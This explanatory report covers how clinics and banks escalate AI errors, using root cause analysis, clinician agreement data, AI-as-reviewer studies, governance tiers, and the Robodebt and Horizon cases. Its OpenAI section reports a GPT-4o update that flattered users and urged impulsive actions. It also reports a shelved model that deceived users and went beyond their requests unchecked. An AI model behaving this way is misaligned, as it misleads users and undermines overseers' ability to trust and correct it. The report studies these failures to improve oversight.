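A root cause analysis also traces how the instruction came to be there. Perhaps the operator wrote it, each test message dealt with only one subject, and no clinician read the instruction or the test messages. Correcting the instruction would fix this error, but the next instruction would go live in the same way unless a clinician had to approve it. The one-label rule is also worth examining. *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data* (2026) describes a design in which separate classifiers rate a message on several scales and software combines the ratings to route it. Under this design, a message could be both a refill request and clinical. The design routed messages reliably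 in a test, but the messages were synthetic and probably tidier than real ones.

Results from five versions of one message perhaps don't apply to other messages, so the specialist should repeat the most informative reruns on ten or so others that were misfiled. If the new instruction corrects eight of ten, the other two have a different cause and need their own diagnosis. If two changes each correct the label, the reruns can't show which repair is better, because that depends on cost and on what else each change affects.

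### Looking for other patients

Once the clinic knows the cause, it can search past cases for other people affected by the same error, which is called a look-back. The cause determines which cases to search. If the software had been cutting off long messages, the clinic would search the long ones. Here the cause is an instruction, so the search starts from the day it took effect. The search should also cover more than heart failure, because the same instruction would have hidden mentions of chest pain, fainting or suicidal thoughts in any message that asked mainly for something else.

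No single search will find everyone. The clinic could combine several:

- messages labelled "refill" that contain words for symptoms, including everyday ones such as "puffy", "tight shoes" or "extra pillows";
- refill requests for diuretics and other heart medicines, whatever the message said;
- patients who went to the emergency department or into hospital within 30 days of a "refill" message;
- past refill messages that get a different label when the AI reads them again under the corrected instruction.

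Suppose the instruction was live for 26 weeks and the group's clinics received 26,000 refill requests in that time. The operator reruns all of them, and 3%, or 780, are now classified as clinical. At two minutes each, a nurse needs 26 hours to read them. She should begin with the last two weeks, which is about 60 messages and two hours' work, because those patients are the most likely to be ill and still untreated.

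The corrected AI will miss some messages too, so the nurse also reads a random 300 of the remaining 25,220. Even if she finds nothing, up to 1% of the remaining messages, or about 250, could still contain a hidden symptom. Searching hospital admissions also helps because it doesn't depend on how anyone worded a message or how the AI interpreted it.

AI can also help search the medical records themselves, which are slow and expensive to read by hand. *A medically grounded LLM agent–based tool to detect patient safety events* describes one such system and cites research suggesting that more than 95% of the safety events documented in medical records never reach the official reports. A look-back that searched only the reports would therefore miss most of these events.

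### How often do specialists disagree?

All of this assumes that the nurse is right about the label. The largest body of evidence on whether clinicians agree about AI outputs comes from HealthBench, OpenAI's test of how well AI models handle medical conversations. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 yes-or-no judgements by 186 physicians on whether an AI's answer met a particular criterion. The physicians were grading answers for a benchmark rather than investigating incidents or looking for causes, so the figures are only a rough guide to what happens in a root cause analysis.

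The physicians agreed on 77.5% of the 29,511 cases. They said yes 77% of the time, and two people who said yes at random that often would agree on about 65% of cases. The physicians' agreement was therefore only a little more than a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement. Statisticians call this fraction kappa.

The identity of the physician doing the grading explained only 2.4% of the variance in the yes-or-no labels, while the criterion explained 15.8%. Neither explained the remaining 81.8%. Some of that remainder must reflect ordinary differences between good and bad answers, which the calculation didn't separate out, so it shouldn't all be read as unexplained disagreement. But the 2.4% suggests that a hospital can't solve the problem by identifying one unusually strict reviewer. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of the seven most unusual graders, the disagreement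 rate changed by 0.06 percentage points.

Information made a clearer difference. Physicians had separately marked some of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty in them.

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases with disagreement |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| Only true medical uncertainty | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 28.0% |

Missing context or ambiguous wording multiplied the odds of disagreement among physicians by 2.55, while true medical uncertainty had no detectable effect. In a separate test, missing context alone multiplied the odds by 1.56. Physicians may easily agree that a good answer to an open medical question admits the uncertainty, but when context is missing, each has to fill it in and may do so differently.

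The nurse who reads the refill message without the list of medicines is in that position. One nurse might assume the patient takes diuretics and another that she takes something harmless, and they would disagree about the urgency even though they agree on the medical facts. A complete evidence file would settle that disagreement. But the kind of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and physicians still disagreed on 13% of cases where nothing seemed to be missing, so better files will help but won't make experts unanimous.

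In Mui and colleagues' study, by contrast, two clinicians, apparently from the research team, agreed on all 20 classifications of the five sample cases. Those cases were textbook hazards that came with supporting literature. Borgohain and Mariathas found that disagreement was concentrated on borderline answers, partly because their measure counts a case with split votes as borderline. A hospital should expect clinicians to agree about a daily dose of methotrexate, but much less about whether a slightly swollen ankle can wait until Monday.

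### Second readers and adjudication

A second, independent reader can add a good deal of confidence. Suppose two nurses each judge 87% of messages correctly and make their mistakes independently. They will disagree on about 23% of messages, close to the HealthBench rate, and when they agree they will be right 98% of the time.

Real nurses' mistakes aren't fully independent. If two nurses read a file that lacks the medicine list, they may make the same wrong assumption. Talking to each other before they decide makes this worse, because one may follow the other. Each should write down the expected output alone, before seeing the other's answer or learning what happened to the patient. A nurse who knows that the patient was in intensive care a week later will find it hard to believe that the message ever looked routine.

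Second readings take a lot of specialists' time. If a team gets 20 cases a day and two people read each, that is 40 readings, plus four or five more by a third person to settle disagreements. It makes sense to reserve second readings for cases where a wrong diagnosis would have serious consequences: severe events, diagnoses that would lead the clinic to change or switch off the AI, and decisions to close a worrying case as "no error".

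Before a third person breaks the tie, it helps to find out what the nurses disagree about. If they have understood the facts differently, someone can check the record or phone the patient. If they agree on the facts but not the cause, another rerun may settle it.

Specialists who disagree may also be applying different standards. In *Compositional Reasoning Depth Predicts Clinical AI Failure* (Basu, 2026), two physicians checked 100 AI answers to questions about patients' records. One required only that the core of the answer be right and accepted 26, while the other required complete agreement with a clinician's answer and accepted 13. Their kappa was 0.559, and they disagreed mostly about partial answers. Another expert would only have added a vote for one of the standards. At the clinic, the policy tier should decide how much risk to accept in a refill queue, so the specialists should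 send it the question with both opinions attached.

Some disagreements will remain. Bokov and colleagues note that when patients get a second opinion, it isn't always possible to tell which doctor was right, and that a team can agree on a wrong answer. Mui and colleagues' form has no field for a dissenting view, and a clinic would benefit from adding one. If the same error returns after the fix, the person who disagreed may have had the better explanation.

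### Can an AI model do the reviewing?

Specialists are scarce, but an AI model could read every case. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues, 2026) tested how closely AI models' scores match physicians' on GRAND-ROUNDS, a collection of 9,217 scores that physicians had given to written medical answers. The models scored the same answers under the same marking schemes, and the study compared each model's rate of agreement with the physicians to the physicians' rate of agreement with each other. Two scores counted as agreeing if they were close, for example within one point on a five-point scale.

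| What the answers were about | Best AI model | Physicians with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency department diagnoses | 91% (Claude) | 88% |
| Consultation notes | 82% (Claude) | 77% |
| Step-by-step diagnostic reasoning | 68% (Gemini) | 67% |
| Published diagnostic puzzles | 87% (GPT-5) | 92% |
| Decisions about treatment and next steps | 84% (Claude) | 95% |

The best model for each task matched or beat the physicians on three of the five tasks and fell short on two. This somewhat overstates how well any one model did, because the table uses whichever model scored highest on each task. On diagnostic reasoning, Gemini reached 68%, while GPT-5 and Claude scored about 30%, so a hospital that chose a model without testing it could easily have chosen badly. The largest gap was on treatment and next steps, the kind of judgement the refill message requires, although models and physicians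 were closer there on a measure that corrects for chance. Newer versions of all three models have since come out.

Basu's results look much better for AI. A small model, GPT-4o mini, judged whether each answer about a patient's record was correct. On the 100 answers that the two physicians checked, it disagreed with the strict physician only once, for a kappa of 0.957. Its kappa with the lenient physician was 0.572, about the same as the kappa between the two physicians. In a later check of 79 answers, the model agreed with the majority of three physicians 96% of the time.

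*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) found AI judges less reliable. Afrasyab removed the second half of the user's last message from HealthBench conversations and had four AI models reply. Faulty software might cut off the breathless patient's last paragraph in the same way. A good reply would recognise that something was missing. Four AI judges and two independent clinicians assessed 50 of the replies.

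| Judge | Replies judged appropriate |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72% |
| Grok 4.3 | 66% |
| More lenient clinician | 70% |
| Stricter clinician | 52% |

All four AI judges were more lenient than the stricter clinician, but only GPT-5.5 was clearly more lenient than the other clinician, so the result depends partly on which clinician is used as the standard. Combining the judges' votes didn't solve the problem. The stricter clinician rejected eight of the 31 replies that all four judges approved. With only 50 replies, these figures are imprecise. Some of the shortened messages were also still answerable or unrelated to medical care, but on the 28 replies where important clinical information was missing, the gap between the AI judges and the stricter clinician was wider.

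The three studies are fairly consistent if one considers what the AI had to compare each answer with. Basu's judge had a clinician's answer and only had to decide whether the two matched. The models in GRAND-ROUNDS had a marking scheme. Afrasyab's judges had a single criterion and had to notice what was missing. The AI did worst on this last task, which is the closest to a first diagnosis, when nobody has yet written down what the right output would have been.

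This suggests using AI after the specialist's diagnosis more than in place of it. Once the nurse has written the expected output for the refill message and a few others like it, a model can compare thousands of past messages with her examples. That would remove much of the reading from the look-back, and she could check a sample of the messages the model cleared.

AI is less convincing at naming causes. Basu's judge recognised correct answers every time in the later check, but it matched the physicians on 89% of reasoning errors, 83% of omissions and 73% of invented facts. *LiveMedBench* (2026), another test of medical AI, prompts a model to act as a "Senior Medical Auditor" and give the root cause of a wrong answer in one sentence. The model is given only the case, the wrong answer and the right one, so it can identify what the answer left out but not a wrong threshold or a message that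 the software cut short. The job title doesn't add much either, since Bokov and colleagues cite studies in which giving a model an expert role didn't reliably improve its answers.

Sorting finished diagnoses is easier than making them. The Children's Hospital Association's *Uncovering Patient Safety Trends with AI* (2025) describes a project in which an AI sorted root causes that people had already written down, with 91% accuracy for broad categories and 83% for narrower ones. Its developers still had to stop it from adding problems that weren't in the report. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI) warns that AI reviews of safety events can produce generalisations that miss the root cause, and that the tools still don't match staff's understanding of their own hospital. Mui and colleagues would let AI sort cases and look for patterns but leave the final classification and the corrective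 action to people.

A clinic should avoid having an AI model review its own work. In Afrasyab's study, GPT-5.5 approved 86% of its own replies, while the other three judges approved 70% of them on average. Some of that gap arose because GPT-5.5 was a more lenient judge in general, and the rest is too uncertain to attribute to favouritism, but using a reviewer model from another company is a sensible precaution.

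The clinic should also test the reviewer on cases that its own specialists have already diagnosed, and count the errors it wrongly clears separately from its false alarms. Training the reviewer on such cases can help. Buckley and colleagues trained a fairly small model on physicians' scores for 2 to 46 cases per task, and its agreement with physicians rose by 4 to 15 percentage points. Showing the untrained model five examples in the prompt helped on some tasks and hurt on others. But a model trained this way also learns the habits of the people who scored its examples. If the clinic's nurses have underrated the seriousness of swollen ankles, the AI reviewer will do the same in every message it reads.

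## When does an error call for a change of policy?

Once a specialist has diagnosed the refill error, the clinic knows why the AI misfiled the breathless patient's message, but not how the AI should handle such messages from now on. In the invented case, the cause was an instruction to label each message by its main request. The operator can delete that instruction in a minute, but the policy tier should decide what replaces it, because the new instruction will determine which patients a nurse reads about first.

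### Signs that a diagnosis is not enough

An error most clearly calls for a change of policy when no rule covers the case or two rules conflict. Suppose the clinic's triage policy sends any new symptom to a nurse, while its refill policy sends every refill request to the pharmacy team. The breathless patient's message falls under both. The operator who wrote the AI's instruction picked one, probably without noticing. The specialist can't say which policy should have taken precedence, because the clinic never decided.

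Specialists may also agree on the facts and still disagree about what to do. Suppose two nurses accept that one in 50 patients who mention mildly swollen ankles in a refill request has something serious. One nurse wants to phone all 50 that day. The other thinks three days is soon enough, given how many other people need a call. It helps to ask each of them what new information would change their mind. If the first nurse says she would accept a later call at one in 500, the clinic should check the figure. If neither can name anything, they differ about acceptable risk, and the clinic should escalate the question.

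A fix can also burden or endanger people who had nothing to do with the error. If more messages go to the nurses, patients already in their queue wait longer, and when the nurses are near capacity, even a modest fix can add hours. These patients don't appear in the error report, and neither the operator nor the nurse has the authority to decide on their behalf.

Whether an error calls for a change of policy doesn't depend on how severe it was. A dangerous error may need no new rule if its cause was simply technical, while a harmless one may reveal two policies that can't both be followed.

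### Should every mixed message go to a nurse?

Forwarding every refill request that also mentions the patient's health to a nurse seems safest for the clinic. Suppose the group's clinics receive 1,000 refill requests a week, 200 of them mention the patient's health, and 20 of those 200 need a nurse. Reading a message takes two minutes.

| Rule | Messages a nurse reads each week | Reading time | Patients missed |
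|---|---|---|---|
| Label by the main request | 0 | None | 20 |
| Send messages that mention a symptom on a list | 60 | 2 hours | 4 |
| Send every message with clinical content | 200 | 6 hours 40 minutes | 0 |

Reading the records on the list takes seven and a half minutes for each of the 16 patients found. Extending the search to the wider rule takes another 4 hours 40 minutes and finds four more patients, at 70 minutes each. The extra time is well spent if one of the four has heart failure, but hard to justify if it is taken from the phone line that other sick patients are trying to reach. A nurse can supply every figure in the table, but choosing a row also means deciding which patients have to wait.

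*Governing Generative AI in Healthcare* (Akgün and Akgün, 2026) proposes sorting the outputs of language models used in hospitals into four tiers: drafts, reminders, suggestions such as a possible diagnosis, and claims about medical evidence. If a tool moves into a higher tier during use, the checks for the highest tier it reached would apply to the whole interaction. The same principle would favour the widest rule for incoming messages, which treats a message as clinical if any part of it is.

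The comparison is limited because the framework classifies what the AI writes, not what the patient writes. Its triggers are events such as a drafting tool starting to suggest diagnoses. In the refill case, the AI's whole output was the word "refill", which looks administrative and would set off none of them. Nobody has tested the framework yet, and it doesn't solve the problem of the mild headache, which would go to a nurse along with the breathlessness.

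The clinic could adopt the widest rule for four weeks, though it probably shouldn't keep it permanently. The trial would take about 27 hours of reading and replace the guesses in the table with real counts. The clinic could also send each mixed message to the pharmacy team and a nurse at the same time, so that a patient doesn't wait longer for her tablets because she mentioned her ankles.

Joyce and colleagues want the governance body to decide in advance who is accountable for final safety-related decisions. At the clinic this might be the medical director, who would first consult the manager responsible for making the nurses' time available. The nurse who diagnosed the error should be able to order the widest rule as a temporary precaution. The medical director would then have to confirm or replace it by a set date.

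### Who sits at the policy tier?

The refill decision needs somebody who can judge how long each symptom can wait, somebody who knows the clinic's legal duties, somebody who controls the nursing budget, and somebody who knows what the software can do. It also affects people who write to the clinic assuming that a person reads the whole message. In *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, a white paper from a US surgeons' society, Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues (2026) recommend that each hospital set up a committee of clinicians, AI and informatics experts, and patients, and appoint a Chief Health AI Officer to oversee every clinical AI tool in use. They argue that when each department buys and runs its own tools, nobody sees the risks across the whole hospital.

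Bryan Health, a US health system that Joyce and colleagues describe, has separate groups for clinical matters, IT and security, law and compliance, quality, and data analytics. Each group has written 12 questions about proposed AI tools. A central workgroup first decides whether a tool needs all five reviews, then combines the answers into one risk profile. The description doesn't mention patients. The process covers tools that Bryan Health is thinking of adopting, and in March 2026 it was still working out criteria for overseeing them after adoption. A hospital with such a process has most of the right people in place, but it still has to give them the job of responding to errors.

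The policy tier should be separate from the team that deployed the AI. Joyce and colleagues recommend that the two share no members where possible. The deployment team argued for the tool, wrote its instructions and told colleagues that it worked, so it would be judging its own work if it decided whether to switch the tool off. The drawback of separation is that outsiders know less about the tool and have to rely on the deployment team's account of it. The policy tier should therefore hear from that team without giving it a vote.

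For small clinics without enough people for two teams, Akgün and Akgün suggest that the senior clinician on duty classify and check the AI's outputs, while the facility's management stays accountable. They would also limit the AI to drafts and reminders unless a larger hospital or a regional health authority can help with oversight.

A committee can also exist only on paper. Akgün and Akgün use the term "epistemic placebo" for oversight that looks complete but lacks at least one of four things: a reviewer who knows the field, a defined process, consequences for ignoring it, or a record of what the reviewer did. An auditor could check the clinic's committee quickly by asking for the reviewer's name, the last few decisions (accept, reject or change), and proof that the committee can overrule the people who run the AI.

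### What the policy tier can order

| Order | In the refill case | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| New rule | Refill requests that mention a listed symptom go to a nurse as well | Nurses' time |
| Narrower use | The AI files only scheduling requests and forms | Staff sort refill requests by hand |
| Pause | Staff sort every message until the AI passes a new set of tests | All patients wait longer |
| Withdrawal | The clinic stops using the tool | The clinic loses whatever the tool did well |
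| Look-back | Nurses search 26 weeks of past refill requests | Many hours of reading, some of it for nothing |

The clinic can combine a look-back with any of the other responses, and should usually order it first, because a better rule won't help patients the AI has already misfiled. The specialist can design the search, but someone who controls a budget has to approve a week of nurses' time.

Pausing the AI should require less authority than restarting it. If the operator or a nurse can stop the AI and only the committee can start it again, the worst outcome of a false alarm is a few days of sorting by hand. Joyce and colleagues want the escalation pathway to include plans for pausing a tool in an emergency and for decommissioning it.

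Leaving a faulty tool in place may have legal consequences. Hashimoto and colleagues write that a US hospital that fails to remove a poorly performing AI could be in breach of its duty to provide safe equipment. They add that formal precedent is scarce, so this is a reading of general negligence law and not a prediction about any particular case.

### Getting the decision back to the people who do the work

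A decision by the committee has no effect until the operator and the nurses can apply it. "Take more care with symptoms" is too vague to apply. The committee could write instead: "A refill request that mentions any symptom on list A goes to a nurse, who reads it the same day. The refill also goes to the pharmacy team. Dr X is responsible for the list and will review it in three months."

Test cases show the operator what the rule means without requiring any medical knowledge. A specialist writes them together with the expected result.

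| Refill request that also | Expected result | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions swollen ankles and breathlessness lying down | Nurse, same day | The original error |
| Mentions sleeping on three pillows | Nurse, same day | The same symptom in other words |
| Mentions a mild headache last week | Refill queue only | Whether the rule catches too much |
| Reports that new tablets ended the breathlessness | Refill queue only | A symptom that has gone |
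| Stops in the middle of a sentence | A person checks it | Missing text |

The operator runs these five cases before the rule goes live and again after every vendor update. Five cases are far too few to estimate how often the AI errs, but a single failure is enough to stop a release. The clinic should keep other cases hidden from the operator. Otherwise the operator may adjust the AI until it passes the five and learn little about how it handles other messages.

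The nurses and pharmacy staff who rely on the label need to be taught that "refill" describes what a patient asked for, not how ill she is. Joyce and colleagues recommend updating training as new risks come up, with guidance on how severe they are and how to report them. They also recommend tracking how staff use a tool, retraining those who need it, and removing access after serious misuse.

### OpenAI's launch of a flattering model

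*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a gap in OpenAI's rules for releasing models that its testers partly noticed. OpenAI says an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. The model flattered users, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

Before the launch, the standard tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the model liked it. But some of OpenAI's expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed the good results against what it called "subjective flags" and launched the update. It later called this "the wrong call".

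The release rules were part of the problem. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, but none of the checks before launch measured it. The tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users and high-stakes topics such as suicide. OpenAI also tested for deception and invented facts, but mainly to track progress. So there was no rule for handling the testers' concern.

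One probable cause was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes together had weakened the signal that limited sycophancy, and that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. That preference would also have made the user trial a weaker check, because people who enjoy flattery will say they like the model.

The rollout finished on a Friday. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the behaviour was unacceptable, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm, a fix of the sort an operator can make. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI later made a larger change. It committed to treating behaviour such as deception, unreliability and invented facts as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's judgement and the metrics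 look good. It also added tests for sycophancy to its release checks.

A workable rule might be to delay a launch when a tester has doubts, until somebody has turned those doubts into a test and run it. OpenAI probably could have built such a test, because it already had researchers working on related behaviour, such as emotional reliance. Blocking launches on doubt alone might be less workable, because it would stop every release if testers always had doubts. OpenAI doesn't say how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine, and this time they were more concerned about tone and style and hadn't named sycophancy as the problem.

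Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 over behaviour of this kind. The company had found high levels of deception and a readiness to go beyond what users had asked without checking with them. The cancellation fits the 2025 commitment, although the report doesn't show that the new rule caused it.

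### Asking clinicians what a good answer is

Later in 2025, OpenAI involved outside specialists in writing the rules. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) describes work with more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners on conversations about psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance on the AI. The clinicians wrote ideal answers, rated answers from different models and advised on the general approach. OpenAI released the updated model on 3 October, according to the *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (OpenAI, 2025).

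Some of the questions were only partly clinical. OpenAI had to define unhealthy attachment in order to train a model not to encourage it. Its guide covers signs that a user is becoming attached to the model at the expense of relationships, wellbeing or obligations. A psychologist can describe what such attachment does to people, but how far a company should discourage customers from enjoying its product is a policy question.

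The clinicians agreed on whether an answer was desirable 71% to 77% of the time. This is close to the physicians' rate on HealthBench, and both rates include agreement by chance. For roughly one answer in four, OpenAI had to choose between specialists or write a rule that neither side fully agreed with, and it doesn't explain how it did so.

The decisions went back to the people who build the models in a form they could use. OpenAI made the Model Spec more explicit, wrote detailed guides to good and bad answers, and added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to the standard tests for future models. It reports these results:

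| Subject | Reduction in undesired answers compared with GPT-4o, as rated by clinicians | Automated test score, previous GPT-5 and new version |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 39% | 27%, then 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 52% | 77%, then 91% |
| Emotional reliance | 42% | 50%, then 97% |

The two columns compare the new model with different predecessors, and both use deliberately difficult conversations. The automated tests measure how well the model follows OpenAI's own guides, so a score of 97% shows that the model follows the written rule but can't show that the rule was good. The clinicians' ratings are better evidence of whether the rule was good, though OpenAI organised and published them too.

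In May 2026 OpenAI extended this work to dangers that build up over several conversations. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier signs of serious risk that the model can consult later. Mental health experts helped decide when to create a note, how much past conversation it should cover and how long the model should use it. In OpenAI's tests across separate conversations, safe answers rose by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52% in cases of possible harm to others.

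The notes also have a drawback for users, because a company now keeps a record of someone's worst moments, if only for a limited time. In OpenAI's evaluations, the notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy, so some presumably contained mistakes. Clinicians can judge how much a note helps the model respond safely, but whether that benefit justifies keeping the note is partly for the users it describes to decide.

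Withdrawing a model can also be a hard policy decision. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5, then brought it back after complaints from paying users, some of whom preferred its warmth. OpenAI (2026) announced that the model would be retired from ChatGPT for good on 13 February 2026, saying that newer models now had the qualities people had missed and that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* points out that this could still be hundreds of thousands of people, and that petitions against the decision had more than 20,000 signatures. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that some users loved the model and that it was causing others harm. Users should therefore have a say in such a decision, but no single user can speak for all of them. The withdrawal was also partial, since OpenAI's *Retiring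 GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* said software developers could still use the model in their own products.

### Robodebt

Two older scandals, Robodebt and Horizon, show what happens when people low in an organisation, or outside it, can see a fault and the people in charge don't act on it. Robodebt was a data-matching scheme with a simple formula and Horizon was accounting software, so neither involved modern AI. They are relevant because public inquiries have examined both in far more detail than anyone has examined an AI error, and because the failures lay mainly in how the organisations handled what they knew.

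Robodebt was an Australian government scheme to recover overpaid welfare benefits. It took a person's yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits. Averaging gives her A$1,000 of income in every fortnight, including those when she earned nothing, so she appears to have been overpaid. The scheme would then send her a debt notice.

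People could challenge a debt at a tribunal, which ruled in 2017 that the government could not legally enforce debts calculated in this way. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports the public inquiry's finding that in 431 cases going back to 2016, the tribunal wasn't satisfied that an averaged debt was accurate. The inquiry also found another 114 cases in which the tribunal accepted averaging without considering the legal principles that might have made it unlawful. The department didn't appeal against the 2017 ruling or similar ones that followed, and it kept using the method. The tribunal, in the specialist's role, kept correcting single cases while the department left the rule behind them in force.

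The department had two conflicting sets of rulings, which is a sign that somebody senior needs to settle the rule. An appeal would have forced a decision on the rule, but instead each person who won got relief from one debt. LSJ, an Australian legal magazine, reports that about 430,000 debts were eventually reimbursed, for a total of more than A$720 million. There was roughly one critical ruling for every 1,000 of those debts, so a trigger based on the share of all debts overturned would have shown an error rate of about 0.1%, even though 79% of the 545 rulings on averaging were critical.

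The rulings didn't change the policy partly because people didn't read them. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that the manager of the department's appeals branch hadn't read the 2017 decision. She told the inquiry that a branch of 400 people couldn't read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year. That is about 33 decisions per person, though the staff had other work. Nobody needed to read them all, because if one clerk had recorded the reason for each loss, the same reason would have appeared hundreds of times.

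But ignorance doesn't explain everything. According to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, the scheme was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, and the government continued it until November 2019. The inquiry found that the department "felt free to reject the reasoning" of rulings against it. Through a better reporting line, senior officials would have learned something that at least some of their staff already knew. They also needed a duty to respond to such rulings, by appealing or changing the method, and to put their reasons in writing.

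The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, several of which amount to an escalation structure. It recommended that the departments identify tribunal cases that raise significant legal or policy questions and report them to senior officials, including the head of the social services department. It also recommended that managers have a process for reviewing and answering feedback from front-line staff, and that senior executives spend some time serving the public themselves. Officials who leave legal advice in draft should record why, and the social services department should do so within three months. A clinic could also require a recorded reason when a specialist's diagnosis is left in draft, since an unfinished report about the refill queue is easy to ignore.

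### Horizon

The Post Office in the United Kingdom began installing Horizon, an IT system that Fujitsu supplied and ran, in its branches in 1999. When Horizon showed that a branch had less money than it should, the Post Office usually held the subpostmaster who ran the branch responsible. Courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters, most of them in prosecutions that the Post Office brought itself.

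Fujitsu's support service had tiers. A helpdesk took calls, specialists investigated software faults, and developers changed the code. The specialists wrote recurring faults into a Known Error Log so that colleagues could recognise them in later calls. The log made sense as a tool for technical support, but it wasn't written for the subpostmasters, their lawyers and the courts, who most needed to know that Horizon could produce false shortfalls.

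The records came out when more than 500 subpostmasters sued. The Post Office at first resisted handing over the log. In December 2019, in *Bates v Post Office*, the High Court in London drew on the log and other support records and found that Horizon had contained faults that could cause shortfalls in branch accounts.

In 2010, staff from Fujitsu and the Post Office discussed a fault that had affected the accounts of about 60 branches. Someone wrote in a note of the meeting that the fault could affect court cases in which branches disputed Horizon's figures, but listed this as a risk to manage, and the prosecutions continued. The public inquiry led by Sir Wyn Williams, a retired judge, concluded in the first volume of its report in July 2025 that a number of Post Office employees, some of them senior, knew or should have known that the early version of Horizon could make errors.

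A log of known faults is therefore useful for escalation only if it records who relies on the faulty output. When the clinic's operator logs that the AI labels some messages about symptoms as refill requests, the entry could list the decisions that depend on the label, such as who reads a message first and how long it may wait. The person accountable for each decision would get a copy and have to reply by a set date.

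## How do banks escalate an AI's mistakes about financial rules?

Banks divided up responsibility for errors long before they used AI, and most large ones use three "lines of defence". The first line is the business staff who run the accounts, the app and customer service, and who own the risks that come with them. The second line is risk management and compliance, which sets limits for the business and challenges its decisions. The third line is internal audit, which checks whether the other two do their jobs. It reports to the board instead of to the managers whose work it checks.

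### How the lines fit the tiers

The team that runs the app's AI belongs to the first line and forms the operator tier. The compliance officer who diagnoses the AI's errors belongs to the second line and the specialist tier. The policy tier consists of senior managers from the business, risk and compliance, who answer to the board. Internal audit is not part of the policy tier because auditors who decided how the AI should treat unclear messages would later have to audit their own decision.

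| Who | Line | Tier | Job when the AI misfiles a dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team that runs the app's AI | First | Operator | Contains the error and saves the evidence |
| Compliance officer | Second | Specialist | Decides what the message legally was, and why the AI mislabelled it |
| Senior managers | First and second | Policy | Decide how to treat unclear messages and whom to repay |
| Internal audit | Third | None | Tests months later whether all this happened |

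Audit is still useful for escalation because auditors can bypass the tiers. If an auditor finds 40 misfiled disputes in a queue that the head of the app thinks is working well, the auditor can report them to the board's audit committee without the head's agreement.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, includes a version of the three lines in its risk governance guidelines for large banks. It has proposed raising the threshold for these guidelines from $50 billion in assets to $700 billion. Most large banks could then use whatever risk framework suits them best, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). They would probably still choose to keep the three lines.

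### SR 26-2 and effective challenge

Banks have used statistical models for decades to price loans and detect fraud, and US regulators have had guidance on errors in these models since 2011. On 17 April 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced that guidance with a shorter document, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which the Federal Reserve issued as SR 26-2. The regulators expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets and to smaller banks that depend heavily on complex models.

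Banks don't have to follow SR 26-2. A bank that ignores it will not receive "supervisory criticism" for that alone, but regulators can still act if poor control of models leads to a violation of law or to unsafe or unsound practices.

Its most useful idea for escalation is "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by people with the expertise to judge the model, enough independence to be objective, and the standing to get things changed. At the bank, a compliance officer who knows Regulation E and doesn't report to the head of the app has the expertise and independence, but she lacks the standing if she can only send the app team a memo. The product manager who chose the AI has the standing but isn't independent.

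Effective challenge therefore gives the specialist some of the authority that a three-tier structure reserves for the policy tier. Like the nurse at the clinic, the compliance officer could order a temporary change until senior managers decide, such as sending all payment complaints to a person.

SR 26-2 also warns that a sound model with accurate outputs can be risky if a bank misuses it. An AI that sorts messages well enough for a weekly report on customer satisfaction may be dangerous once its labels determine who reads a dispute and when.

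### The footnote on generative and agentic AI

A footnote in the guidance excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. It describes both as "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still covers other kinds of AI if they meet its definition of a model, which is a method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to produce quantitative estimates. That leaves out software that just follows fixed rules. So whether the guidance covers the AI that misfiled the disputed charge depends on how the vendor built it.

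| How the software picks the label | Does SR 26-2 cover it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A script looks for words such as "fraud" | No | Fixed rules are not a model |
| A classifier trained on past messages gives each label a probability | Probably | It is non-generative AI with a numerical output |
| A language model reads an instruction and writes the label | No | It is generative AI |

All three could file the same message as a complaint, and the customer would wait equally long in each case. If a bank replaced its classifier with a language model, the guidance would no longer cover the same task.

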